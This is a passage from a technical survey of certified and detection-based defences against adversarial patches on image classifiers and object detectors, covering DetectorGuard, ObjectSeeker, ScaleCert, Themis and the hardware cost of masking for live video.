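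The certificate assumes that all altered pixels lie in one connected region, and that the defender knows an upper limit on its size. The region may be anywhere, including on top of the object. Han, Xu and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 32.3% for PatchGuard on ImageNet with a patch covering 1% of the picture. A later version of PatchGuard and ScaleCert, which both guarantee only an alarm, reached 36.3% and 60.4% respectively. The small receptive fields also reduce accuracy on clean pictures. A network with fields of 17 by 17 pixels is about as accurate on them as AlexNet, a classifier from 2012.

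### DetectorGuard: detect the object or raise an alarm

A detector returns a list of boxes, so a proof about one label does not carry over directly. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) dealt with this by running a robust classifier alongside an ordinary detector and comparing their results.

The robust classifier has a receptive field of 33 by 33 pixels and turns an image of 416 by 416 pixels into a map of 48 by 48 features. It then predicts whether each window of 8 by 8 features contains an object. The system keeps only the confident predictions and discards their class names, which leaves a rough map of where objects are. It then erases every area of this map that the detector's boxes cover. If a large cluster remains, the detector seems to have missed an object, and the system raises an alarm. When only the detector finds an object, the system keeps the detector's result, so the robust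 classifier can miss many objects without making normal detection worse.

The proof covers the worst a patch could do to the map. The classifier sets all negative evidence to zero, so an attacker can at most remove the evidence from the features the patch reaches. If enough evidence remains to form a cluster wherever the patch is placed, the object is certified, which means the system will either detect part of it or raise an alarm.

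The certificate covers hiding attacks with one patch. Xiang and Mittal tested it with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of a 416-by-416 picture. They measured certified recall, the share of all real objects for which the guarantee holds. On KITTI, a set of pictures taken from a car, it was 30.6% for patches far from the object, 10.9% for patches close to it and 2.1% for patches on top of it. The detector was YOLOv4, set to find 80% of the objects in clean pictures. Certified recall was higher for large objects. In PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs of 20 kinds of object, the system could certify about 60% of dogs against patches close to them.

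DetectorGuard needs one pass of the detector and one of the second network. On KITTI this took 56 milliseconds with two graphics cards running in parallel, the same as the detector alone, or about 101 with one card. Both times exceed the frame budget of 33 milliseconds. False alarms may be the bigger problem on a road. The system raised one on 1.7% of clean KITTI pictures, which would average one every two seconds at 30 frames per second. During an alarm it returns no boxes, and Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could then hand control back to the driver.

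### ObjectSeeker: hide half the picture

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the alarm and the need to know the patch's size. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and runs an ordinary detector twice for each line, once with each side masked. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two masks covers the patch completely. This works for a patch of any shape or size, as long as some line misses it and enough of the object remains visible on the other side.

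If a patch is on a wall to the left of a pedestrian, a line between them lets the detector see the whole pedestrian without the patch. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, every mask that removes it also hides part of the body, so the detector has to recognise the person from the head, the legs or one side.

The system also runs the detector on the unmasked picture, and then has to merge all the boxes. An attacker might exploit this step by creating a false box that causes the system to delete a correct one. To limit this, the system deletes a box from a masked picture only if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the unmasked picture. Suppose the true object covers 10,000 pixels, and a masked picture gives a box of 6,000 pixels that lies entirely within it. Any box that replaces this one must cover more than 0.6 × 6,000 = 3,600 pixels of the object. At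 least 36% of the object therefore stays inside a box of the right class. More generally, the guaranteed share is

(0.6 · B − E) / A

where A is the area of the object, B is the area of the box from the masked picture, and E is the part of that box outside the object. Boxes that survive this step can only grow when the system merges them, so they still cover the object.

The table compares the two defences' certified recall against one square patch covering 1% of the picture. Both use the YOLOR detector, whose recall on clean pictures was 80% for VOC and 60% for COCO.

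| Defence and pictures | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| DetectorGuard, COCO | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

The guarantee behind ObjectSeeker's figures also covers the object's class, unlike DetectorGuard's. AP on clean pictures fell by only about one point. If an attacker can put the patch anywhere, the figures in the last column are the relevant ones, because a patch on the object is the hardest case. Some of these failures are unavoidable because the patch is larger than 47.2% of the objects in COCO and can cover them completely.

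The guarantee is also weaker than the usual standard for a correct detection. In these tests, a box counted if it had the right class and overlapped any part of the object, so a box around the whole picture would pass. Xiang and colleagues built a stricter version that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. It certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO. None of these certificates covers appearing attacks.

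With two patches, the system needs a mask for each, and the number of mask combinations grows quickly. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 200 VOC pictures with two patches of 0.5% each. Certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches on it. These figures are estimates rather than full proofs, because they checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions.

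The main obstacle to using ObjectSeeker on live video is its running time. Thirty lines in each direction give 120 masked pictures, so the detector runs 121 times per frame. Even the smallest YOLO26 model, which needs 1.7 milliseconds per image on a T4, would take about 206 milliseconds to do these runs one after another, six times the frame budget. Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds on VOC with eight graphics cards and other speedups. They also suggest running the defence on only some of the frames, or on recorded video.

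### Certification in 2026

A certified rate is measured on clean test pictures, so a camera system cannot use it to decide whether to trust the picture it has just received, which may already contain a patch. Earlier defences based on masks cannot certify such a picture if the patch has changed its label, because that label conflicts with the one predicted when a mask covers the patch.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this for image classifiers. The system first checks whether any pair of masks changes the label. If one does, it looks for a single mask after which two further masks make no difference, and returns the label under that mask. To certify the result, it checks that the label also stays the same under a third further mask. This proves that adding one more patch anywhere could not change the label. The clean original differs from the attacked picture by exactly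 one patch, so the system must give both the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the classifier can misclassify even a clean picture.

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels that a real attack had made the classifier mislabel. MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of them with a patch 16 pixels wide, and 24.8% with a patch 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, the best earlier defence of this type, certified none. On clean pictures, MRCert certified fewer than PatchCURE, 57.8% against 63.5% with the smaller patch. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

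MRCert does not cover detectors. Xiang and Mittal suggest passing each detected box to a robust classifier to check its class, so MRCert could still help a car read signs, but only after the detector had found them. When Zheng and colleagues compared defences for detectors in 2025, the two certified ones were still DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, and both scored below the best defences without proofs.

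## 2020–2022: Why a patch's effect is local and fragile

Certified defences try masks all over the picture because they don't know where the patch is. If patches left a recognisable trace inside the network, a defence could try masks in only a few places. From 2020 to 2022, researchers tested whether the cause of the wrong output stays in a small region of the network's feature maps, as it does in the picture, and whether the wrong output disappears when a mask covers that region. Such a defence needs the cause to stay local so that it can find the patch, and needs masking to work so that it can undo the patch's effect.

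### How a small patch reaches the whole picture

Before building PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues studied why patches work so well on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Each position in its last feature map has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, but its input images are usually only 224 by 224, so a patch can influence nearly every position in that map.

However, a feature depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field, and the effect of other pixels falls off roughly like a bell curve. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) draw on an earlier theoretical result: in a stack of N similar layers, the width of the full receptive field grows in proportion to N, but the width of the part that matters in practice grows only with √N. They measured an effective radius of 71 pixels for ResNet-50. A patch therefore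 has a strong effect on the features at its own position and a weak one on features much farther away.

### Patches that hide objects they do not touch

Lee and Kolter had shown on a webcam that a patch can hide objects elsewhere in the image. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) measured this effect on YOLOv2 in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They put a 100×100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416×416-pixel images and made a separate patch for each object class. They tested each patch only on images where no object of its class overlapped that corner.

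The patches cut mAP from 76.9 to 56.2. Saha and colleagues ignored false boxes at the patch, so this drop comes from worse detection of the real objects. In a similar test with a new patch for each picture, plain white and random noise patches had no effect. Some classes were much easier to hide than others. AP fell from 79.3 to 29.7 for aeroplanes but barely changed for dining tables. On pictures taken from a car, AP fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

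They also changed the later layers of YOLOv2 to process each position separately, which makes the receptive fields much smaller. The new detector's mAP was 59.6 both with and without a patch, which is good evidence that distant patches work through large receptive fields. The change also lowered mAP on clean pictures by 17 points, which shows why designers keep those fields large. A gentler method penalised the detector during training whenever pixels outside an object's box influenced its score. That detector scored 76.1 on clean pictures and 64.8 under attack.

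YOLOv5s, a later detector, has the same weakness. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, trained it on dashcam pictures and shows a street scene in which one patch makes every detected object vanish, while a white patch of the same kind does not. Over 100 videos, with the patch drifting across the picture, mAP fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Part of that drop may be due to the patch covering objects.

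### Unusually large values at the patch

Large receptive fields explain how a patch affects so many features, but not how it outweighs the rest of the picture. Xiang and colleagues studied this by making a separate class prediction at each position in ResNet-50's last feature map, using patches that covered 3% of each picture. In a test with ten classes, the patch raised the share of wrong predictions from 15% to 56%. Although the other predictions were still right, the classifier as a whole got 99% of the pictures wrong because some of the wrong predictions were extremely strong.

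Yu and colleagues worked out how strong the patch's features have to be. At each position, a feature map holds one value per filter, and together these values form a vector. The length of this vector, called its norm, measures how strongly the network responds there. Let fᵢ be the vector at position i in the clean picture and dᵢ the change that the patch causes. If both the clean vectors and the changes point in the most effective directions, the patch can change the label only if

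√2 · Σ‖dᵢ‖ > Σ‖fᵢ‖

For example, if a map has 49 positions and every clean vector has length 10, the changes must add up to more than 490 / 1.41, or about 347. A patch that affected all 49 positions equally would need to change each by about 7. If it can affect only nine positions, it must change them by an average of about 39, almost four times the length of a clean vector. Using the effective receptive field of ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues estimated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average clean length. This held for 99.2% of the pictures they tested.

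Their defence, feature-norm clipping, shortens any vector that is much longer than average:

g = f · min(1, α m / ‖f‖)

Here m is the average vector length in that feature map and α sets the limit. With m = 10 and α = 1.1, a vector of length 40 shrinks to 11 and keeps its direction, while a vector of length 9 stays the same. They applied this step throughout the network, which added about 5% to the computation.

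Under adaptive attacks with patches covering 5% of the picture, clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.3% to about 59%. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 76.1% to 73.3%. Local gradients smoothing reached at most 1% accuracy under attack in the same test. Clipping was less effective against patches made for a single picture, where accuracy fell from 58% to 51% with a slightly stricter limit. It can also fail when the object produces only weak features, as with a picture of chocolate sauce.

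The calculation applies to classifiers that average over the whole picture. A detector predicts each box mainly from nearby features, so a few very large values elsewhere cannot determine the prediction in the same way. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that a patch against a detector must produce large values.

### The strongest values in the first layer

In *ScaleCert*, Han and colleagues looked for the patch in the network's first layer. They added up the values of all filters at each position and marked the 200 positions with the highest totals. These are the superficial important features, called "superficial" because they come from the layer nearest the picture. The 200 make up about 1.6% of the 12,544 positions in ResNet-50's first layer.

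First-layer features have small receptive fields, so a strong value in one marks a precise place in the picture. Finding the strongest values also takes little computation. Han and colleagues say deep features are less useful for locating a patch because clean pictures also produce concentrated regions in them, around the object that decides the label. Tracing which deep features matter also requires a slow calculation backwards through the network.

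They grouped the 200 positions with a standard clustering program. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures with a patch at a random position, the strongest values formed a single cluster in about 75% of cases. Without a patch, more than 75% of the pictures had more than three clusters. In their 2022 paper on video, which introduces a defence called Themis, they repeated the measurement on 12,000 pictures from FLIC, a collection of film stills showing people. About 86% of the patched pictures had one cluster, and 97% had at most two. About 80% of the clean pictures had more than three.

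The other 20% of clean pictures had three clusters or fewer, so a defence that masked every concentrated cluster would sometimes mask ordinary things. Han and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of masking the cluster. On the FLIC pictures, this raised the share of patched objects the detector found from 17.9% to 72.8%. In clean pictures, the detector still found 97.4% of the objects. *ScaleCert* reports a similar result for classification, using patches that covered 5% of the picture. Locating and masking the patch raised accuracy from 14.0% to 85.8%.

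Some of this recovery is expected, since masking the whole patch leaves the clean picture with a hole in it. The measurements show that the strongest values usually locate the patch and that the network can usually still detect objects despite the hole. The figure of 97.4% may understate the harm the hole does, because the mask could fall on the background in clean pictures, but the patch was on the person in the attacked ones. Masking part of the person probably explains some of the 27% of patched objects that the detector still missed.

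### Why the patch might have to start strong

Han and colleagues suggest that a patch produces strong first-layer values because it covers only a small region, and a weaker signal would fade as it passed through the layers. A real object, by contrast, gives the network many consistent clues, such as edges, parts and shapes, which later layers combine. In the example they plot, the strongest first-layer values are much higher in the patched picture than in the clean one, while the remaining values are similar.

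Measurements by Yu and colleagues complicate this explanation. They compared the change at the centre of the patch with the average length of a clean vector at four depths in ResNet-50. The ratio was 1.05 after the first group of blocks, then 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39. The patch's signal was therefore only about as large as an average clean vector at the earliest point they measured, and it grew relative to clean vectors deeper in the network.

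The two results can both be true. The first group of blocks ends ten layers into the network, so Yu and colleagues did not measure the first layer itself. They measured the average change at the patch, whereas Han and colleagues looked only at the highest values. But if later layers can amplify a patch, a weaker initial effect might sometimes be enough. Han and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis, and it is a plausible one.

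### How ScaleCert uses these values

*ScaleCert* combines the masks of the minority reports defence with a network that keeps only the 10% to 20% of first-layer positions with the strongest values and sets the rest to zero. After some retraining, the network is almost as accurate as before. Most of the picture no longer affects the label, so the system only has to try masks that overlap the areas feeding the remaining positions.

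Han and colleagues calculate that the minority reports defence needs 36,481 network passes for an ImageNet picture and a patch covering 2% of it, or about 49 seconds on an Nvidia V100 graphics card. *ScaleCert* merges neighbouring masks and needs as few as 25 passes, which take 219 milliseconds. That is still more than six times the frame budget, and the result is only an alarm about a single label. The removal procedure in Themis adapts the idea to detectors and video.

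The certificate holds even if the hypothesis that patches start strong is wrong, because first-layer patch values too weak to be among those kept are discarded, and if they are strong enough to be kept, one of the masks covers the patch. The guarantee also holds fairly well for large patches, with a certified accuracy of 42.7% for patches covering 8% of the picture.

### Can a patch be both effective and inconspicuous?

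If a patch needs strong values to work, those values also reveal it, and an attacker who weakens them to hide the patch makes it useless. Xiang and colleagues proved a version of this for PatchGuard, but the proof relies on that network's small receptive fields. For ordinary networks, it has to be tested by experiment.

Han and colleagues tested it with an adaptive attack on an ImageNet classifier. The attacker minimised

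−log P(target) + α · Σ(w₁ ∗ p)

where P(target) is the probability of the wrong class that the attacker wants, p is the patch, and w₁ ∗ p stands for its first-layer values. A larger α puts more weight on keeping those values low. When α rose from 0 to 0.01, the rate at which the defence correctly judged whether and where a picture contained a patch fell to 82.1%. But the attack success rate fell to 7.9%. The attacker had made the patch somewhat harder to find and had lost nearly all of its effect.

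This evidence is weaker than it may seem. *ScaleCert* and the Themis paper report the same figures, so they count as one result. The experiment tested only one kind of penalty, on a classification task. That penalty lowers the sum of the first-layer values, but the defence relies on where the highest values are, so an attack aimed more directly at the defence might do better.

Changing other properties of patches weakens the attack less. Saha and colleagues trained a network to recognise pictures containing their corner patches, and it was right 98.3% of the time. They then made new patches designed to fool both this network and YOLOv2. The network's accuracy fell to 5.5%, and the attack was almost as strong, with an mAP of 57.7 compared with 56.2 for the original patches. Smoother patches again got past local gradients smoothing in the Themis paper, cutting the detection rate with that filter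 from 59.1% to 19.8% while attack success stayed high.

Later tests on detectors give the dilemma some support. In *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2023) introduced Z-Mask, which looks for unusually strong values inside the network. They report that it withstood adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the same for Z-Mask and for Jedi, a defence that looks for image regions with high entropy, meaning disordered pixel values. Suppressing either property weakened the patches, so the adaptive attacks gained little. SAC, which uses a trained network to outline patches, was much easier to bypass.

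The strongest opposing evidence comes from classifiers. *IAP* (2025) describes patches that are hard for people to see, and reports high success rates against six defences, including Jedi, SAC and digital watermarking. Patches made with Brown and colleagues' method succeeded between 0% and 46.8% of the time against the same six. Jedi had resisted adaptive attacks in another study, but on a different task and against a different kind of patch. None of the six defences looks for strong first-layer values, so the result does not directly contradict Han and colleagues, but it does show that an effective patch can be hard for both people and several kinds of defence to detect.

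Han and colleagues also assume a single patch. Victorica (2025), in *Saliuitl*, points out that an attacker can use several, with different shapes and sizes. The strongest values might then form several clusters, as they do in a clean picture, and masking one patch would leave the others working. When Zheng and colleagues tested Z-Mask on YOLOv3, going from one patch to three lowered AP only from 77.5 to 71.3, but these were standard patches, not designed to evade Z-Mask. Patterns that cover a whole garment are harder to defend against, because a mask large enough to remove the pattern would also hide most of the person.

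## 2022: Finding and masking the patch in live video

Themis, the defence that Han and colleagues built on these strong first-layer values, aims to restore the correct boxes during an attack, because an alarm alone is little help to a car that has to decide whether to brake. Trying masks all over the picture would be too slow for live video, so Themis masks only the few places where the first layer responds most strongly, and it runs this search on only one frame in ten.

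### How Themis picks its candidates

While the detector processes the frame as usual, Themis searches the first feature map for strong values. Ranking thousands of positions to find the top 200, as in the earlier measurements, would take time and extra circuitry for every frame. Themis instead marks a position as strong if

h(i,j) > 0.75 · max h

where h(i,j) is the total of all filter values at that position and max h is the highest total in the frame.

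Themis then slides a square window across the map one position at a time and keeps each window in which more than 85% of the positions are strong. Many neighbouring windows around one patch pass this test, so Themis groups windows that overlap by more than 30% of their area and keeps only the middle one from each group.

In an invented example, the highest total in a street scene is 8, so every position above 6 is strong. A window of 10 by 10 positions passes if at least 86 of them are strong. It contains 88 strong positions on a poster, 95 on a pedestrian's shirt and 87 on the grille of a parked car, so it passes in all three places. On a brick wall it contains only 30 and fails. The window one position to the right of the shirt window also passes, but the two overlap by 90%, so they count as one. The three candidates are the poster (A), the shirt (B) and the grille (C).

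Because the threshold depends on the highest value, something elsewhere in the scene can make the search miss a patch. If a reflection on a windscreen reached 12, the threshold would rise to 9, and a patch with values around 8 would no longer be a candidate.

The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size, because the search window must be that large. If the patch is larger, the mask leaves part of it uncovered. Too large a window is also a problem, since a patch 33 pixels wide fills only about 6% of a window 130 pixels wide and could hardly make 85% of the positions strong. Han and colleagues tested patches of both sizes on still pictures, but they don't explain how they set the window for such a wide range. *PatchCleanser* copes better with an overestimate. When the assumed patch area was four times the true area, its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, although its certified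 accuracy fell.

### How the vote works

Themis then blacks out one candidate region at a time and runs the detector on each masked picture. If exactly one result differs and all the others agree, Themis treats the region masked in that picture as the patch and uses that result. If there is only one candidate, Themis does the same whenever the masked result differs from the unmasked one. Otherwise, it treats the picture as clean and uses the most common result.

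The table shows what this rule does in five versions of the street scene. "Found" and "missed" refer to the pedestrian.

| Scene | No mask | Mask A | Mask B | Mask C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, at B | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed | B is the patch, pedestrian found |
| No patch | Found | Found | Found | Found | No patch, pedestrian found |
| Patches at A and B, each strong enough alone | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | No patch, pedestrian missed |
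| Patches at A and B, both needed | Missed | Found | Found | Missed | No single exception, vote tied |
| No patch, but mask B covers most of the pedestrian | Found | Found | Missed | Found | B is "the patch", pedestrian missed |

The third row shows the most serious weakness. Whether Themis masks the poster or the patch on the shirt, the other still hides the pedestrian. All four results agree, so the picture looks clean even though the search found both patches.

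Masking pairs of candidates would solve this example. Only masking A and B together would bring the pedestrian back, so one result would again differ from the rest. But k candidates form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three candidates need 3 extra runs of the detector and six need 15. *PatchCleanser* tested combined masks on image classifiers. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% against two patches of 1% each.

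The last row of the table shows the opposite error. Any difference triggers the rule, so masking a real object triggers it too. Themis could avoid this by accepting only masks that make an object appear, but then it could not stop appearing attacks, where masking the patch makes a false object disappear. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the vote makes mistakes but report that they are rare.

The paper also describes the vote in terms of one label per picture, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes. Suppose two pedestrians each wear a patch that hides only its wearer. The detector finds neither pedestrian in the unmasked picture, only the first when the first one's patch is masked, and only the second when the other patch is masked. These three results differ, so no mask is the single exception. A separate vote for each place in the picture would find both patches. A working system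 would also need a rule for comparing lists of boxes, which the paper does not give.

### An independent test with several patches

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) tested the search and masking steps of Themis with more than one patch. They replaced the vote with a simpler rule that raises an alarm if masking any candidate changes the output. They also tried many values for the two thresholds and reported the best results. The table gives the share of clean and attacked pictures that this version judged correctly. It includes only attacks that had changed the output, and guessing would score about 50%.

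| Task | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Detecting people (INRIA) | 87.9% | 92.6% | Not tested |
| Detecting 20 kinds of object (VOC) | 80.5% | 83.5% | Not tested |

The ImageNet results fit the argument about two patches. Each additional patch was as large as the first, so masking one probably left enough of the attack to keep the wrong label. In the detection tests, each of the two patches was half the size of the single one. Both may have been needed to hide the object, in which case masking either would bring it back and raise the alarm. This case is the fourth row of the earlier table, where the original vote finds no single exception. The good detection results therefore don't show that Themis would have restored the hidden people.

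Byrd Victorica and colleagues also criticise the fixed thresholds. The best setting varies with the pictures, the model and the attack, and an attacker who knows the setting can try to make a patched picture look clean at that threshold. Their defence, SpaNN, repeats the first-layer measurement at 20 thresholds and gives the results to a small network. When they designed patches to evade SpaNN on a person detector, the patches also evaded the Themis search much more often than expected from Han and colleagues' adaptive attack. This may be partly because the patches had become weaker. The modified Themis raises an alarm only when masking changes the output, so it does not flag a patch that no longer hides anyone.

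### Following the patch between key frames

The search and the extra detector runs take too long to repeat on every frame, so Han and colleagues run the full procedure only on every tenth frame, which they treat as a key frame. They tested two ways of protecting the nine frames in between, each suited to one of the two kinds of video system described at the start.

If the system runs the whole detector on every frame, Themis moves the mask. It uses optical flow to estimate where the patch has moved since the key frame, blacks out that area and runs the detector once on the masked frame. The rest of the new frame stays visible, so the detector can still find a cyclist who has just entered the scene.

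If the system reuses features from key frames, Themis computes them from the masked picture, so the patch doesn't affect the features it moves to later frames. Han and colleagues split the network into front and back parts where the feature map becomes smaller than 56 by 56. Splitting it later would save more computation, but errors in the estimated movement do more harm on a coarser map.

Both methods depend on a correct decision at the key frame. If Themis misses the patch there, the object can stay hidden for a third of a second, during which a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels about 5.5 metres. A patch that comes into view just after a key frame can fool the detector for almost as long. If Themis masks a real object by mistake, the mask follows that object until the next key frame. Han and colleagues say that Themis could also work with key frames chosen based on the video's content,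 but they tested only the fixed interval.

### Why a slightly misplaced mask still works

Optical flow is never exact, so the mask drifts away from the patch between key frames. The drift does little harm because a patch usually works only when most of its pattern is visible. The adversarial T-shirt, for example, could fail when a hand covered part of it.

The tests on still pictures support this. Han and colleagues found that on COCO the search located an average of only 50% of each patch, yet the detector found 91.4% of the attacked objects after masking, compared with 22.8% before. If a patch stopped working only when the mask covered all of it, an average of 50% would mean that at most half of the patches had stopped working. Even if the 22.8% of objects detected before masking all belonged to the other half, the total could not exceed 72.8%. Many of the patches must therefore have stopped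 working when the mask covered only part of them.

Errors in the flow matter more when moving features than when moving a mask, because they also shift the detector's boxes. Suppose the estimate is 15 pixels too far to the right. A mask 60 pixels wide still covers three quarters of a patch of the same width, and if that is enough to stop the attack, the detector places its box correctly because it works from the actual frame. With moved features, the box may be 15 pixels off. For a pedestrian 100 pixels wide, the IoU is then 85 / 115, or about 0.74, so the box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

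### Results on still pictures

For the still pictures, Han and colleagues added patches digitally at random angles. They placed the patch inside an object's box in FLIC, LSP (photographs of people doing sports) and COCO, and anywhere in the picture in ImageNet. They attacked only objects and pictures that the network had recognised correctly, so the recognition rate before the attack was 100%. The table compares Themis with local gradients smoothing, the 2019 filter that darkens sharp texture.

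| Pictures | No defence | Local gradients smoothing | Themis | Share of patch area located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIC | 11.9% | 71.9% | 96.2% | 72% |
| LSP | 6.8% | 23.3% | 91.3% | 81% |
| COCO | 22.8% | 70.8% | 91.4% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 14.0% | 59.1% | 85.8% | 88% |

Themis did better on all four, by the widest margin on LSP, where the filter restored few of the people. But these patches were not designed to evade either defence, so the table shows only how well each handles an attacker who doesn't know about it.

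The two figures in the ImageNet row probably measure classification rather than box detection, because Han and colleagues had already reported them for a classifier in *ScaleCert*. The evidence on detectors therefore comes from the other three rows, two of which cover only people.

The FLIC result is also much better than the 72.8% in the same paper's preliminary experiment, which only masked the cluster of strong values. Han and colleagues do not explain the difference. The complete method may do better because it tries several candidates and keeps the one that changes the result, so it does not depend on the first cluster being the patch.

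### Results on the T-shirt videos

The video test ran YOLOv2 on indoor and outdoor recordings of people wearing the adversarial T-shirt of Xu and colleagues. The patterns covered 2% of the frame on average, or about 59 by 59 pixels in a frame of 416 by 416, the size Xu and colleagues used.

Without a defence, YOLOv2 detected 4.4% of the attacked people when it ran on every frame and 4.8% when it reused features. With Themis, the rate was above 93.8% for every version tested. Searching only the key frames lowered the rate by less than 5 percentage points compared with searching every frame.

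Han and colleagues also measured mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. When the detector ran on every frame, mAP was 0.03 without a defence and between 0.53 and 0.68 with the different versions of Themis. Searching every frame gave the best result. Moving the mask lowered mAP by less than 0.03, whether the flow came from a conventional program or a neural network, while moving the features lowered it by 0.15. At an IoU of 0.5, however, moving the features worked as well as a full search, so the system still found the people but placed their boxes less accurately. That could be enough for a security camera that only has to detect people, but a car needs more accurate boxes to determine whether a pedestrian is in its lane.

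The starting rate of 4.4% is surprisingly low. In Xu and colleagues' own test, YOLOv2 still found the wearer in about 43% of filmed frames, even with a high confidence threshold of 0.7. Han and colleagues do not say which videos or threshold they used. They may have selected frames in which the attack worked, or set a higher threshold. Selecting such frames would exaggerate the improvement, because some wearers would have scored just below the threshold, and a small change to the picture could raise their scores above it.

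The paper also gives no mAP for similar videos without the pattern. YOLOv2 makes errors even when it is not under attack, so the gap between 0.68 and a perfect score of 1 does not show how much of the attack's effect remained. The paper does not report how often the defence wrongly masks something in clean video, which matters for a camera that almost never sees a patch. At three key frames per second and an error rate of 1%, the defence would mask something harmless about every 33 seconds.

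Han and colleagues measured accuracy on video with only one detector, YOLOv2, which dates from 2016. Their only adaptive attack was on ImageNet pictures, so they did not test a printed pattern designed to evade both the detector and Themis on video. In particular, nobody in the videos wore two patches that could each hide the wearer alone.

They did not test accuracy on driving footage either, where the search would be harder than with people walking past a camera. A patch on a road sign looks four times as wide at 10 metres as at 40, so one window size would have to suit both distances. The mask would also have to grow between key frames as the car approached. Optical flow is also less reliable from a moving car, and little can be inferred from the T-shirt videos about how much error the mask can tolerate on a road.

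## 2022: What the defence costs in chip area, time and energy

Themis has to rerun the detector for every suspicious region, and the chip in a camera or a car has little time to do so. Han and colleagues therefore designed extra circuits for the chip that runs the detector. They call the hardware overhead "negligible" in their abstract and again in the 2024 journal version. That is fair for the chip area, which grows by about 1%, but the time per frame grows by much more.

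### Why masking is slow

A frame with three candidates takes four runs of the detector instead of one. The minority reports defence, which tries masks all over the picture, would take far longer. Han and colleagues estimate that it would need 1,446 seconds for one picture of 224 by 224 pixels on a chip like theirs. If that covers the 36,481 network passes they had counted in *ScaleCert*, each pass takes about 40 milliseconds, so even one pass exceeds the frame budget.

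The search for candidates is also a poor fit for accelerators, the chips that run neural networks. An accelerator is mostly a grid of small multipliers with memory close by, so data rarely has to come from outside. This design suits the multiplying and adding in a network layer, but the search involves sliding a window across a map and counting strong values. On a graphics card the search took a noticeable part of the total time, and a purpose-built circuit sped it up by a factor of 746.

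### What Themis adds to the chip

Han and colleagues started from a design that had 2,304 multipliers in four arrays and was modelled on Eyeriss, a well-known research accelerator. They added a search circuit, a small memory and a voting circuit.

When the window moves, the search circuit updates its count of strong positions instead of recounting them all. In a hypothetical example, a 10-by-10 window contains 88 strong positions. When it moves one column to the right, the circuit subtracts the 9 strong positions in the column that drops out and adds the 6 in the new column, which gives 85. It reads 20 positions instead of 100. The search adds almost no delay because it needs only the first layer's output and runs while the rest of the detector processes the unmasked frame.

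The memory saves work on the masked runs. A masked frame is identical to the original outside the mask, so most of the results from the first run still hold there. In the paper's example, a mask of 50 by 50 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224 leaves 95% of the pixels unchanged. The chip has to recompute the features under the mask rather than set them to zero, because each filter adds a constant to its output even where the picture is black. It also has to recompute a border around the mask, because a filter centred just outside the mask still reads some of the blacked-out pixels. The first layer therefore processes a region of 53 by 53 pixels, or 5.6% of the picture.

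During the first run, the chip stores the values around each candidate region in a memory called the masked neuron buffer. For a masked run, it joins the stored border to the masked region, computes the new features and inserts them into the map from the first run.

In the first layer of YOLOv3, the chip can reuse 98% of the computation. Each further layer spreads the mask's influence over a wider area, so less can be reused deeper in the network. Over whole networks, reuse shortened the masked runs by 53% on average. The saving was 74% for Faster R-CNN but only 29% for RetinaNet, a deeper single-stage detector.

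The unmasked run still takes its full time, so reuse made the complete procedure only 1.20 to 1.75 times as fast on COCO pictures. The two values are probably for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, respectively. If so, both are consistent with an average of about 1.4 masked runs per picture. For RetinaNet, for example, (1 + 1.4) / (1 + 1.4 × 0.71) is 1.20.

The voting circuit compares the results in pairs and needs only a few clock cycles. A detector would require matching lists of boxes, which takes more computation, so the paper's figures for this step are probably too low.

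### The cost of checking one frame in ten

With the full procedure on every frame, processing took 3.3 times as long as without a defence. If the system runs it on one frame in ten and the other nine take their normal time, the average is

0.1 × 3.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.23

The time per frame should therefore rise by about 23%, plus the time taken by optical flow. Han and colleagues report an overhead of 25.0% for YOLOv2, 17.7% for YOLOv3, 15.5% for RetinaNet and 22.9% for Faster R-CNN. The last three are below 23% even though they include optical flow.

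One reason may be that 3.3 is an average and the true factor differs between detectors. The percentages may also measure lost frames per second, since they appear in a discussion of frame rates. If each frame takes 1.23 times as long, the frame rate falls by 1 − 1/1.23, or 19%. The four reported figures average 20%, and optical flow could account for the small difference. If the percentages do measure lost frames per second, the 25.0% for YOLOv2 means that each frame takes 33% longer.

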